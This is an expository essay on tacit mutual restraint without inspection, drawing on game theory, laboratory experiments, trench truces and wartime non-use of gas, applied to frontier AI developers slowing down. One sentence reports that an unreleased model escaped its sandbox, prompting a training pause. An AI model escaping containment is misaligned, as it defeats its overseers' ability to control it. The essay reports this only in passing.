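# Tacit mutual restraint without verification and its prospects among AI developers

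## What tacit restraint without verification is

Tacit mutual restraint occurs when rivals hold back from something useful to them because the other side is holding back too, without having negotiated an agreement. For example, two armies may each have a stock of poison gas. Either would gain by using it if the enemy did not retaliate, but both would be worse off if both used it, and neither can inspect the other's depots. Will both keep holding back, and what could end their restraint? Limits of this kind lasted to the end of some wars and broke down within a year in others.

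Frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability, face a version of this question in late 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of such companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace on September 12. By the end of November, Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Some slowing has begun before the companies have agreed on any way to check one another.

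### What counts as tacit restraint

Holding back is tacit restraint only if it depends on the rival holding back too. Each side could do the thing, would benefit from it, and would probably do it if the other side did. Making restraint conditional in this way is *reciprocity*. A *breach* is an act that crosses the limit the rivals have been keeping, and *retaliation in kind* is doing the same thing back to the side that committed the breach.

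A treaty differs from tacit restraint in that negotiators write the limit down and governments bind themselves to it, but without inspection the difference can be small. The European countries that fought in the Second World War had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical agents in war but provided no inspectors. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied how enemies bargain, denied in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the signatures alone explained why those countries did not use gas. He considered any understanding about gas "voluntary and reciprocal". The Protocol gave both sides a rule they could choose to keep, and the threat of retaliation with gas enforced it. A treaty that nobody inspects can thus supply the wording of a limit and leave the rivals to enforce it, so such treaties belong in the same study as unwritten limits.

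In an informal spoken understanding, two leaders or two heads of intelligence tell each other what they will refrain from doing but put nothing in writing. Each can then hold the other to a promise. Under purely tacit restraint, each side can only guess what rule its rival is following from what the rival has and has not done.

One-sided renunciation means giving something up regardless of what the rival does. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI would have had this reason to stop even if every competitor had continued at full speed. The pause would become tacit restraint only if OpenAI prolonged it because its competitors were also holding back.

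A side may also lack the interest or ability to act. An army that has no gas, or expects the wind to carry it back over its own men, is not holding back because of the enemy. All of these cases look alike from the outside, since in each of them nothing happens. Telling them apart requires knowing what a side would have done after a breach, which usually takes evidence of its plans, such as stockpiles, standing orders and what its leaders told one another in private. Even then, the motives may be mixed.

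### Verification and observation

*Verification* means agreed procedures, such as inspections, by which each side checks that the other complies. *Observation* is whatever a side learns about its rival without such procedures, by its own means or from public sources. It can come from spies, radar, newspapers or enemy shells landing in one's own trenches.

Several historical limits had no verification and needed none, because the victim of a breach would have known about it almost at once. In the Korean War, as Schelling recounts, the United States did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and Manchuria, and did not use nuclear weapons. Its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan.

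Whether a limit can last therefore depends less on the presence of inspectors than on which act the limit covers. Soldiers notice a gas attack, but not a gas factory far behind the front or a laboratory working on a better gas. Breaches of a limit on using a weapon are generally easier to detect than breaches of a limit on making or owning it, and breaches of a limit on research are harder still to detect.

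In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, asked every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. He called this the key step for making any commitment to slow down verifiable. Anthropic committed to the step without waiting for the others. Admitting evaluators lets rivals learn more about Anthropic, but they have agreed to nothing in return, and Anthropic learns nothing about them. Mutual verification would begin when the others admit evaluators too.

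### How rivals find a limit without talking

Before two rivals can trust each other to keep a limit, they need to have the same limit in mind. If one air force believes the rule is "no bombing of cities" and the other believes it is "no bombing of residential districts", the first will see some raids as breaches that the second thinks are allowed. Schelling (1980) worked on this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He studied what he called mixed-motive games, in which the players want different outcomes but there are some that both badly want to avoid.

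He tried several such games on acquaintances and others, using written questions. In one, two people each wrote down a claim to part of $100 without talking, and they could share the money if their claims added up to no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another, two players each commanded an army on a map. Each wanted as much land as possible but also wanted to avoid a clash, and had to order troops to a line without knowing the other's orders. Of the 22 people who commanded one army, 14 drew their line along the river, as did most of those who commanded the other. The 15 players on both sides who ignored the river drew 14 different lines, so only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them would have avoided a clash.

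The river and the even split are *focal points*, solutions that rivals can each expect the other to pick without talking because they stand out. A focal point need not be fair. In a coin-calling game, one player won $3 and the other $2 if both called heads, the amounts were reversed if both called tails, and neither won anything if the calls differed. In the first role, 16 of 22 people chose heads, as did 15 of 22 in the second, so most people in the second role settled for the smaller prize. One side can also supply the focal point alone. Schelling imagines two parachutists, one of whom happens to remark, before the plane fails, that he would head for the highest hill if he ever had to meet somebody down there. The other will go to the hill even if he hates climbing, because neither has heard any other proposal.

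Schelling argues that rivals settle on limits that differ in kind, not in degree, because of what each side expects after a concession. A bargainer who has demanded 60 percent and retreats to 50 can hold firm there. If he retreats to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding, since nothing distinguishes 49 from 48. Likewise, troops who fall back to a river can expect the enemy to expect a stand there, but they can't if they fall back a mile beyond it. A side at a focal point can at least ask "If not here, where?", in Schelling's words, to defend its position.

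Schelling's main example is gas. "Some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. The armies could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for the defender, or only after a warning, and Schelling grants that some of these rules might have made sense or treated the two sides more equally. But each side could only guess which rule the other had in mind, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chances of any limit. "No gas" required no guessing, and it also makes a breach easy to recognize, which matters a good deal when there are no inspectors. A single gas shell breaks the rule, whereas under a "some gas" rule the army that was shelled has to work out whether the shell was allowed.

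The same reasoning covers other limits of the early Cold War. The United States gave the French in Indochina material but not people. Schelling thought that Washington could have added air support and still shown a recognizable limit by sending nothing else, but that it could not have conveyed a limit on the *amount* of air support. He doubted that the two sides in Korea could have kept to a maximum size of atomic bomb, although they did keep to using none. He returned to the point in *Arms and Influence*, asking why a side that used ten nuclear weapons would not use eleven, or a hundred. Rivals who bargain only through their actions can't easily agree on detailed terms.

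Retaliation in kind fits this account because it shows the other side which act provoked it. Schelling observed that when Moscow restricted the travel of American diplomats, Washington first thought of restricting the travel of Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating in fisheries or trade.

A limit of this sort can also grow stronger the longer it is kept. In a 2008 preface, Schelling counted sixty-two and a half years without the use of a nuclear weapon in war, including five or six wars in which one side had such weapons and did not use them. He had argued in the 1960s that past non-use was itself part of the reason the weapons continued to go unused. The record shows that an all-or-nothing limit can be durable. It is weaker evidence for reciprocity, because in wars such as Vietnam and the Falklands the enemy had no nuclear weapons to reply with.

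Schelling's experiments also call for some caution, because his sample was small and, by his own account, informal. More importantly, his players could not gain by deceiving each other. Each lost unless he did what the other expected, so once both had seen the focal point, neither had a reason to depart from it. A general who could win a battle with a surprise gas attack does have such a reason. Schelling claimed only that the theory shows where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement, and he thought the non-use of gas and the limits observed in Korea were better evidence that such agreements are possible. Why anyone would keep to the terms when they could gain by breaking them is a separate question, and the answer depends on the payoffs.

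### Two games: the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theorists usually use the prisoner's dilemma to model restraint when each side is tempted to abandon it. Two rivals each choose once, at the same time, whether to hold back or go ahead. In each cell of the table, the first number is one's own payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
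| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Go ahead** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 5 for the temptation to go ahead alone, R = 3 for the reward of joint restraint, P = 1 for the punishment when both go ahead, and S = 0 for the "sucker" who holds back alone. If the rival holds back, going ahead yields 5 and holding back yields 3. If the rival goes ahead, doing the same yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Going ahead is better in both cases, so two rivals who reason correctly get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

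Even a side that knows for certain that its rival is holding back does better by not holding back itself, because it gets 5 instead of 3. Inspectors would therefore change nothing if the rivals played only once, because neither side could act on what the inspectors found.

If T falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Going ahead alone is now worth less than joint restraint, perhaps because the action is dangerous to whoever takes it. Each side now does better to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2), but still does better to go ahead if its rival goes ahead (1 against 0). Joint restraint and a race are therefore both stable once they exist.

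Which of the two happens depends on what each side believes about the other. Let q be the probability one side assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 3q, and going ahead has an expected payoff of 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is above one half. If being left behind were a disaster, with S at −3 instead of 0, q would have to be above four fifths. Two rivals who both prefer restraint can therefore still end up racing out of fear. Observation can solve this problem, but it cannot solve a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise is of limited help, because even a side that means to go ahead does better when its rival holds back (2 against 1), and so has a reason to promise restraint falsely.

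The two games are easy to confuse because holding back alone brings the worst payoff in both. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time, but competition and the pursuit of profit stand in the way, so the companies' proposals depend on acting together. That reluctance fits either game. The games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that all its competitors had slowed down. A company that would then slow down too mainly needs good information about its competitors. Such information will not stop a company that would use the opportunity to pull ahead, and one such company may be enough to lead the rest to speed up again.

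## When restraint can hold without inspectors: the game theory

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, neither side holds back, however much each knows about the other. But most rivals, such as opposing armies or competing AI companies, face each other repeatedly, so a side that breaches a limit today may lose more later than it gains now. A short calculation shows how large that later loss must be to deter a breach, and how reliably the rival must be able to detect one.

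### When every breach is visible

Suppose the two rivals face the same payoffs as in the earlier example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, but play repeatedly with no fixed end. Each follows a severe rule, which is to hold back as long as both have always done so and, after any breach, to go ahead in every later period.

The strength of this threat depends on the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts compared with this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the game will stop, for instance because the war ends or the rival goes bankrupt.

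A side that keeps holding back receives R in every period, and the sum R + δR + δ²R + … equals R/(1−δ). A side that breaches receives T once and P ever after, which comes to T + δP/(1−δ). Holding back is at least as good when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying by 1−δ and rearranging gives the condition for restraint when every breach is visible:

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

The numerator is what a side gains immediately by breaching. The denominator is how far its payoff then drops, from the temptation payoff to the payoff in the race that follows. With the example's payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, holding back is worth 30, more than twice the 14 from breaching. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) derives the same threshold from rescaled payoffs.

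Each side would carry out the threat without a court to enforce it, because a side that expects its rival to go ahead forever does best by going ahead too. For the same reason, a race that starts in the first period is also stable, whatever the value of δ. Repetition makes restraint possible, but a race remains possible too, much as in the assurance game, so each side must again judge how likely its rival is to hold back. Suppose the rival either follows the severe rule or always goes ahead. At δ = 0.9, a 6% chance that it follows the rule is enough to make holding back worthwhile, but at δ = 0.6 the chance has to be 50%.

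### When observation is imperfect

Without inspectors, rivals miss some breaches and see others that never happened. Let p be the *detection probability*, the chance that a breach produces a visible sign in the period when it happens, and f the *false alarm rate*, the chance that such a sign appears in a period without a breach. Assume that both sides see the same signs and that a single sign, true or false, starts a permanent race.

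Let V be what joint restraint is worth over and above a permanent race. It brings R−P in the current period. With probability 1−f no false alarm occurs and restraint survives into the next period, where it is worth V again, discounted by δ. So V = (R−P) + δ(1−f)V, which gives

V = (R−P)/(1−δ(1−f)).

A breach brings an extra T−R now and raises the chance of losing V from f to p. Its expected cost is therefore δ(p−f)V. Restraint holds if this cost is at least as large as the gain, or, after substituting for V, if

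δ(p−f)(R−P) ≥ (T−R)(1−δ(1−f)).

On the left, p−f is how much a breach raises the probability of punishment. If alarms were equally likely with or without a breach, a breach would add no risk, however high p was. R−P is the advantage of one period of restraint over one period of racing, and δ appears because punishment starts in the next period. On the right, T−R is the immediate gain from a breach. The last factor, 1−δ(1−f), is the rate at which discounting and false alarms together reduce the value of future restraint. The smaller it is, the more a side loses if restraint ends. With p = 1 and f = 0, the condition reduces to the earlier threshold for δ.

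If δ = 0.9 and there are no false alarms, the condition becomes 1.8p ≥ 0.2, so a detection probability of about 0.11 is enough. Even if eight out of nine breaches would go undetected, a side still does better by holding back, because a breach risks 20 points of future advantage for a gain of 2. With a 5% false alarm rate, the condition becomes 1.8(p−0.05) ≥ 0.29, and p must be about 0.21. False alarms raise the required p in two ways. They make punishment depend less on what a side does, and they shorten the expected period of restraint, which reduces its value from 20 to 13.8.

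The thresholds move quickly when the other quantities change:

| Discount factor δ | Temptation T | p needed with no false alarms | p needed with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.00 | impossible |

So rivals who care about a long future can sustain restraint without inspectors even if they observe rather little of each other's behavior, while those who expect a short future need to observe it almost perfectly. At δ = 0.5, a 5% false alarm rate rules out restraint.

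The assumption that both sides see the same signs matters too. If one side retaliates for a breach that only its own spies reported, the other side cannot tell the retaliation from a new breach. Governments that want their rivals to understand a reprisal therefore have a reason to reveal what they saw, even at some risk to their sources.

### Punishments that end

Under the severe rule, a 5% false alarm rate ends restraint after 20 periods on average, even if neither side ever breaches it. Can rivals keep the deterrent without letting false alarms end their restraint?

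*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models how cartels can maintain restraint when firms cannot see what the others produce. The firms want to produce little in order to keep the price high. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm secretly produces more or if customers happen to buy less. The firms hold production down until the price drops below a set trigger, then compete for a fixed number of periods before returning to restraint.

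In this model, price wars break out even though no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work out that weak demand caused the low price, but they all join the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each could gain by overproducing and restraint would collapse. Green and Porter thought the model fitted the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s well. Using figures close to Porter's estimates for the railways, they described a hypothetical industry in which a price war broke out about once a year and lasted ten weeks. An outsider could easily have mistaken each price war for the end of the cartel.

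In the example, with δ at 0.9, a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection probability p of 0.5, four periods of racing after each alarm are enough to deter a breach. Restraint is then worth 17.3 more than a permanent race, compared with 13.8 under permanent punishment, and the rivals hold back in about 20 of every 24 periods. But the milder punishment requires better observation. It deters a breach only if p is at least 0.42, twice the 0.21 that permanent punishment requires.

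Rivals must also agree on the trigger and the length of the punishment. Green and Porter considered it logically possible for firms to arrive at such a scheme tacitly, but they assumed an explicit agreement because the scheme is complicated. Schelling's doubts about detailed tacit terms also apply here, since nothing makes a punishment of four periods stand out from one of three or five.

### Feuds and forgiveness

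*Tit for tat* is a simpler way to punish for a limited time. A side holds back at first, then copies what its rival did in the previous period. Axelrod (1984), a political scientist, made the rule famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* after it won two computer tournaments between strategies submitted by game theorists and others.

Tit for tat handles mistakes poorly. Suppose both sides follow it and one breaches by accident. The other retaliates in the next period, while the first copies its rival's earlier restraint. The first then retaliates in turn, and the two keep alternating breaches, so each averages 2.5 per period instead of the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it may as easily lead both to breach at once as restore restraint. Over a very long run, even rare mistakes bring the average down to 2.25.

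Generous tit for tat lets some breaches pass. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that in a population of competing strategies that make random errors, it eventually wins out over strict tit for tat. In the philosopher Patrick Grim's summary, the winning rule almost always reciprocates cooperation and forgives about a third of breaches. With the example's payoffs, forgiving more than a third would make alternating between breaching and holding back more profitable for a rival than steady restraint. At one third, an alternating rival gets 5 when it breaches and an average of 1 when it holds back, or 3 per period overall, the same as from steady restraint. At this rate of forgiveness, a mistake sets off two further retaliations on average before restraint resumes.

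In a contrite version, the side that made the mistake accepts one round of retaliation without hitting back, and both sides then return to restraint. Wu and Axelrod, in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), found generosity highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors, and contrition even better at restoring cooperation among players that had. Contrition works only if the side at fault knows it was at fault, as when a gunner fires by accident. Generosity also works after a false alarm, but contrition does not, because the accused side has done nothing wrong and the retaliation looks to it like an unprovoked attack.

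### When the end is known

Everything so far depends on there being a next period. If both sides know that period 10 is the last, neither can lose anything later by breaching then, so both will breach. Nothing they do in period 9 can change that, so neither has a reason to hold back in period 9 either, and the same argument works back to the first period. Restraint can therefore fail from the start, even if every breach is visible.

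The argument does not apply if the end is uncertain, because a side that breaches might always have to face another round. But uncertainty helps only while the chance of continuing stays high enough. If the rivals come to think that each period has an even chance of being the last, δ can be at most 0.5, and restraint in the example holds only if detection is certain and there are no false alarms. Any event after which a rival can no longer retaliate has the same effect as an end date, and an AI developer's approach to a decisive lead would too.

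Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), tested the argument by comparing games with a random end against games with a fixed number of rounds. Players cooperated significantly more when the end was random. According to his later survey with Fréchette, cooperation seems typically to collapse near the end of fixed-length games. Yet players in such games often cooperate a good deal in the first round, contrary to the backward reasoning. Real people seem to follow that reasoning only partly.

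### What players do in the laboratory

In the standard experiment, two people play a prisoner's dilemma for money over a computer network. After every round, the computer continues the match with a known probability, which serves as δ. When a match ends, each player starts another with a new partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, for the part of their survey that covers perfect observation.

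The threshold for δ predicts behaviour once players have some experience. In the first round of their seventh match, 49% of players cooperated where the payoffs and δ made lasting cooperation possible in theory, and 14% cooperated where they did not. In the first match the figures were 51% and 34%, so the gap widened mainly because players learned to stop cooperating where cooperation could not last.

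But at 49%, about half of the players defected where cooperation could have lasted, and in some of those treatments hardly anyone cooperated. The reason appears to be that the threshold leaves out the sucker's payoff S, which matters to a player who is unsure whether the partner will cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also used a stricter test, under which cooperating must be the better choice when the partner is equally likely to follow the severe rule or always to defect. In the report's notation, this requires δ ≥ (T−R+P−S)/(T−S). With the example's payoffs, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and with S at −3 it rises to 0.75. Where δ passed this test, 56% cooperated in the seventh match, compared with 16% elsewhere. Even so, cooperation rates were high only where δ was well above the minimum.

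Players were also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with their next partner, usually a different person, if their previous partner had opened by cooperating. Two groups that start with slightly different expectations can therefore gradually develop opposite habits even when their payoffs are identical.

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) added mistakes to the repeated game. In each round, its 384 subjects could pay 2 points to give a partner between 3 and 8, depending on the treatment. Each match continued after a round with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight, and players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. They cooperated in 49 to 61% of rounds in the treatments where theory allows cooperation to last, and in 32% where it does not.

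With the largest benefit, cooperation stood at 78% without errors and 82% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, which was not a significant difference. It fell to 59% when the computer reversed one in eight. Players were more forgiving when errors were possible. After a first defection by their partner, 42% kept cooperating in the game without errors, compared with 77% at an error rate of one in sixteen and 66% at one in eight. Many explained afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Players commonly waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and few used strict tit for tat.

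A rule that waits for two defections in a row before retaliating can be exploited by a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that this exploitation would be profitable in every treatment with errors, so the patient rule is not stable in theory. Still, in the treatments where cooperation could last, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones against the actual players in the experiment. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

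Noise did more harm when each player received only a private sign of what the other had done. In an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama that the survey describes, the sign was right either 90% or 60% of the time, a gap between p and f of 0.8 or 0.2. First-round cooperation was 78% with the more accurate sign and 44% with the less accurate one. The survey's estimates suggest that about 43% of players would have cooperated with those payoffs if they had met only once, so the less accurate sign seems not to have increased restraint.

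In all these experiments, the players knew the payoffs, the error rate and the chance of another round. Generals and company heads have to guess these numbers, and they disagree about them. The players also risked only a few dollars, while generals and company heads can lose a city or a company. The experiments are better evidence on what makes restraint easier or harder than on how often real rivals will achieve it.

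### More than two rivals

Each additional rival makes restraint harder to keep. Suppose each side independently causes a false alarm in 5% of periods, and any alarm starts a race among all of them. With the example's payoffs and δ = 0.9, two sides can keep to the limit if a breach by either is visible with a probability of at least about 0.27. Five sides need about 0.46, because at least one of them causes a false alarm in 23% of periods.

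Retaliation also becomes harder to target as the number of rivals grows. When a developer abandons restraint in response to a breach, it hurts only the offender if there are two rivals, but with four or five it also hurts those that kept to the restraint, and they may see it as another breach. The firms in Green and Porter's model have this problem even if they suspect a particular firm of cheating, since they cannot punish it without lowering the price for everybody.

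In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) tested how the number of firms affects restraint in laboratory markets with two to five firms. Each firm chose how much to produce, and restraint meant producing less than would maximize its short-term profit. Some pairs showed restraint. Markets with three firms tended to produce the amount theory predicts for firms that ignore the future. Markets with four or five firms never showed restraint and typically produced that amount or more.

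More time did not help the larger groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods. Pairs slowly learned to hold back, but no market of four became permanently collusive, and average production stayed above the competitive prediction throughout. Other laboratories have also found less restraint in larger groups, but with a more gradual decline. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* mentions a study by Fonseca and colleagues in which restraint grew when the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two.

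The leaders of four AI labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, and several other developers are not far behind those labs. These results would be discouraging if developers could observe only one another's output. But the heads of AI companies also publish essays and give interviews about what they would do if the others slowed down, whereas the firms in Fonseca's comparison could not talk.

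Restraint is also harder to sustain when the victims of a breach don't know who committed it. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs, which Dal Bó and Fréchette also review, people in groups of six or fourteen met a random, anonymous partner in every round. Cooperation fell to about the level of a one-shot game, although in theory the fear of starting a general collapse could have sustained it. Among people who kept the same partner, cooperation rose slightly.

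### The trench truces of the First World War

On the Western Front, small groups of soldiers repeatedly held back from harming each other while their governments were trying to win the war. The sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed this "live and let live" system from soldiers' letters, diaries and memoirs in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), and Axelrod gave it a chapter of his book. Between major battles, the same units faced each other for weeks, often a few hundred yards apart. In quiet sectors, their guns fired at the same place at the same hour each day so that everyone could take cover. Night patrols avoided each other, and neither side shelled the roads that carried the other's rations. Ashworth estimated that an average British division spent about a third of its front-line tours this way.

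The conditions for restraint were unusually good. The soldiers expected to face the same enemy the next day, which kept δ high, and shelling was impossible to miss. Retaliation came quickly, often with two or three shots for each one received. Snipers sometimes demonstrated what they could do by firing at a mark on a wall until they had made a hole in it. The soldiers also showed something like contrition. After a German salvo broke a period of calm, a German soldier climbed up and shouted an apology to the British, blaming the Prussian artillery. The infantry could not control the guns behind them, and apologizing helped keep a breach by the gunners from starting a feud between the trenches.

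Axelrod argued that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma, because killing enemy soldiers now would weaken the force they might have to fight in the next battle. The statistician Andrew Gelman has objected that a soldier gained very little by firing, because he drew fire on himself and one fewer enemy hardly improved his chances in an attack that might come weeks later, if he was still in that sector. If Gelman is right, T was lower than R, and the men were playing an assurance game or one even more favourable to peace, in which reassurance mattered more than the threat of retaliation.

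Retaliation makes sense in both games, so the fact that soldiers retaliated doesn't show which one they were playing. The behaviour of different units points towards Gelman's reading. Ashworth found that some elite units, which took pride in aggression, broke the quiet that ordinary units had kept in the same trenches. If so, the truces depended a good deal on which units wanted them. They are strong evidence that enemies can find and keep limits without negotiating, but much weaker evidence that reciprocity alone can restrain a side with a lot to gain.

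The commanders did have something to gain from fighting, because they wanted to wear the enemy down. For a long time they could not stop the truces, since they were miles behind the line and could not tell whether a sniper was missing on purpose. Then they ordered raids on the enemy trenches. A raiding party had to bring back prisoners or show its casualties, and a unit could not easily fake either. The raids let commanders verify that their own men were fighting, and holding them regularly made the truces very hard to keep.

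## Why poison gas was not used between the main powers in the Second World War

Governments in the Second World War sometimes had much to gain from using poison gas, unlike the soldiers who kept the trench truces, who probably gained little by firing. By the end of the war these governments had accumulated at least half a million tons of chemical weapons, yet the main powers hardly used gas on one another. The usual explanation is fear of retaliation, but historians also point to unprepared armies, officers' dislike of gas and a moral taboo. Records of wartime debates over proposals to use gas make it possible to check these explanations.

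### What the Geneva Protocol banned and what each side held

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons, but countries could still make and store them. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific*, countries could also join with reservations that allowed them to use gas against non-members or in reply to a gas attack. A country with both reservations promised only not to use gas first against other members, and it could keep a stockpile to retaliate against anyone who did.

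*The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological weapons from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), records that all the main belligerents had ratified the Protocol except Japan and the United States. The United States had signed it, but the Senate had not ratified it, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985). The table combines American Heritage's production figures with SIPRI's account of civilian protection.

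| Country | Ratified the Protocol | Wartime gas production (tons) | Civilian gas masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | 135,000 | Not considered necessary |
| Germany | Yes | 70,000 | 25 million people unprotected in 1945 |
| Britain | Yes | 40,000 | Enough for the whole population |
| Japan | No | 7,500 | Fewer than 10 million |

SIPRI had no figures for Soviet production, which German intelligence estimated at 8,000 tons a month or more. The best-known agents were mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs and lingers on the ground, and phosgene, which attacks the lungs and soon disperses. Only Germany had the nerve agents tabun and sarin, which disrupt muscle control and can stop a person breathing after a very small dose.

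Most of this gas did not exist when the war began. In 1939 each of the major powers suspected its enemies of being ready to start a gas war, although SIPRI judged that none of them was. They built up stocks to be able to retaliate, and did not have enough to consider using gas first, except as a last resort, until 1941 or 1942.

### British plans against an invasion

In June 1940, as France was collapsing, the head of the British Army, Sir John Dill, proposed spraying mustard gas on any German troops who landed in Britain, whether or not Germany had used gas first. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, quotes his memorandum and the replies. Dill thought soldiers crowded on a beach would make a splendid target. His own chief of staff wrote that some people would "begin to wonder whether it really mattered which side won". The Director of Home Defence objected that Britain would give up the moral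 advantage of keeping its pledges in exchange for a minor tactical surprise, and that German retaliation would be very serious on such a crowded island.

Prime Minister Winston Churchill sided with Dill. On June 30 he wrote that he saw no need to wait for the enemy to use gas, and the air force prepared twelve squadrons to spray the beaches. Britain had little more than 1,000 tons of mustard gas, but SIPRI considers that this would have been effective against the first wave of an invasion.

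The threat of retaliation was weaker than it later became. Germany had four times as many bombers as Britain, but British civilians had masks, and the British did not rate gas highly as a weapon against cities. SIPRI cites some evidence that Britain would have used gas if the Germans had gained a foothold. The invasion never came, so this restraint was never tested. Within a year of reaffirming the Protocol, the British government was preparing to break it because it thought the country's survival was at stake.

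### Public threats and pledges

At first Churchill avoided threatening retaliation in public, because he feared the Germans would take a threat as a sign that Britain was about to use gas first. In January 1941 he even asked his staff to keep anti-gas preparations out of the newspapers and off the BBC.

Churchill changed his mind in 1942, when the Soviet government told him that Germany might use gas on the eastern front. In a broadcast on May 10, he announced that Britain would treat a German gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on Britain, and would reply with gas attacks on military targets throughout Germany. The German government accused him of inventing a pretext and promised the British "a fearful revenge".

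President Franklin Roosevelt gave Japan a similar warning in June, after reports that it was using gas in China. His secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had advised against any public statement, partly because a domestic debate about gas might delay its production. In June 1943 Roosevelt went further and pledged that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first.

Japan replied indirectly in February 1944. It denied having used gas and said it would not use it in future, assuming its enemies also held back. The governments had still negotiated nothing, but by then each had publicly stated much the same rule. These statements also made it harder for the leaders who issued them to use gas first, because anyone on their own side who wanted to do so now had to persuade them to break a public promise.

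Roosevelt did not carry out his threat over China. According to American Heritage, he and his advisers blamed the continuing attacks on local Japanese commanders. SIPRI reports that in June 1944 two American officers inspected Chinese soldiers injured by gas near Hengyang, so the Japanese must have known that Washington was aware of the attacks. After the war, a senior Japanese officer told his interrogators that Japan had known the Americans would not use gas.

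### German deliberations from 1943 to 1945

Gas did not suit Germany's early campaigns, which depended on speed. German tanks would have had to cross or go around contaminated ground, and supply columns would have had to carry protective equipment. Herman Ochsner, who commanded the German chemical troops, wrote after the war that gas would have strained supplies in Russia to the breaking point.

Gas became much more attractive to Germany once it was on the defensive. The Germans are said to have considered using it against the Allied landings at Salerno in Italy in September 1943, and the case for using it was stronger in Normandy in June 1944. Ochsner thought gas could have made whole sectors of the coast impassable. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces in the Normandy landings, believed that his men would have lost their foothold on Omaha Beach if the Germans had used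 even a light sprinkling of mustard gas.

The Allies controlled the air when they landed in Normandy. They planned to answer any German use of gas within 48 hours with two raids on German cities, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified after the war that sensible army officers considered gas warfare "utterly insane" in these circumstances. German supply lines were also vulnerable, because they relied increasingly on horses and the country lacked the rubber to make enough gas masks for them. Some reports mention an order to use gas in Normandy that the German command later withdrew. The landings are the best evidence that the threat of retaliation in kind deterred the use of gas, since Germany had the gas and a strong military reason to use it.

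The deterrent weakened as defeat approached. In the autumn of 1944, the Nazi leaders Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann called for Germany to use its gas stocks, including the nerve agents. Speer testified that he had diverted raw materials from the gas factories to prevent this. He recalled Hitler suggesting at a military conference that gas might stop the Soviet advance, and that the Western Allies might accept its use in the east. Nobody present agreed, and Hitler dropped the subject. After Allied bombers destroyed Dresden in February 1945, Goebbels demanded the use of nerve agents against the British.

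Speer was on trial for his life when he testified, and he had reason to exaggerate his part in preventing gas warfare. Some evidence suggests that Hitler authorized gas in the last months, while other accounts have him rejecting his advisers' calls to use it until the end. Still, these episodes fit the theory of repeated games, in which restraint breaks down once a player expects no further rounds. Leaders who expected to lose everything anyway were less deterred by the threat of destroyed cities. The generals around them seem to have taken it more seriously because, according to Speer, they feared what would follow.

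### Churchill's minute of July 1944

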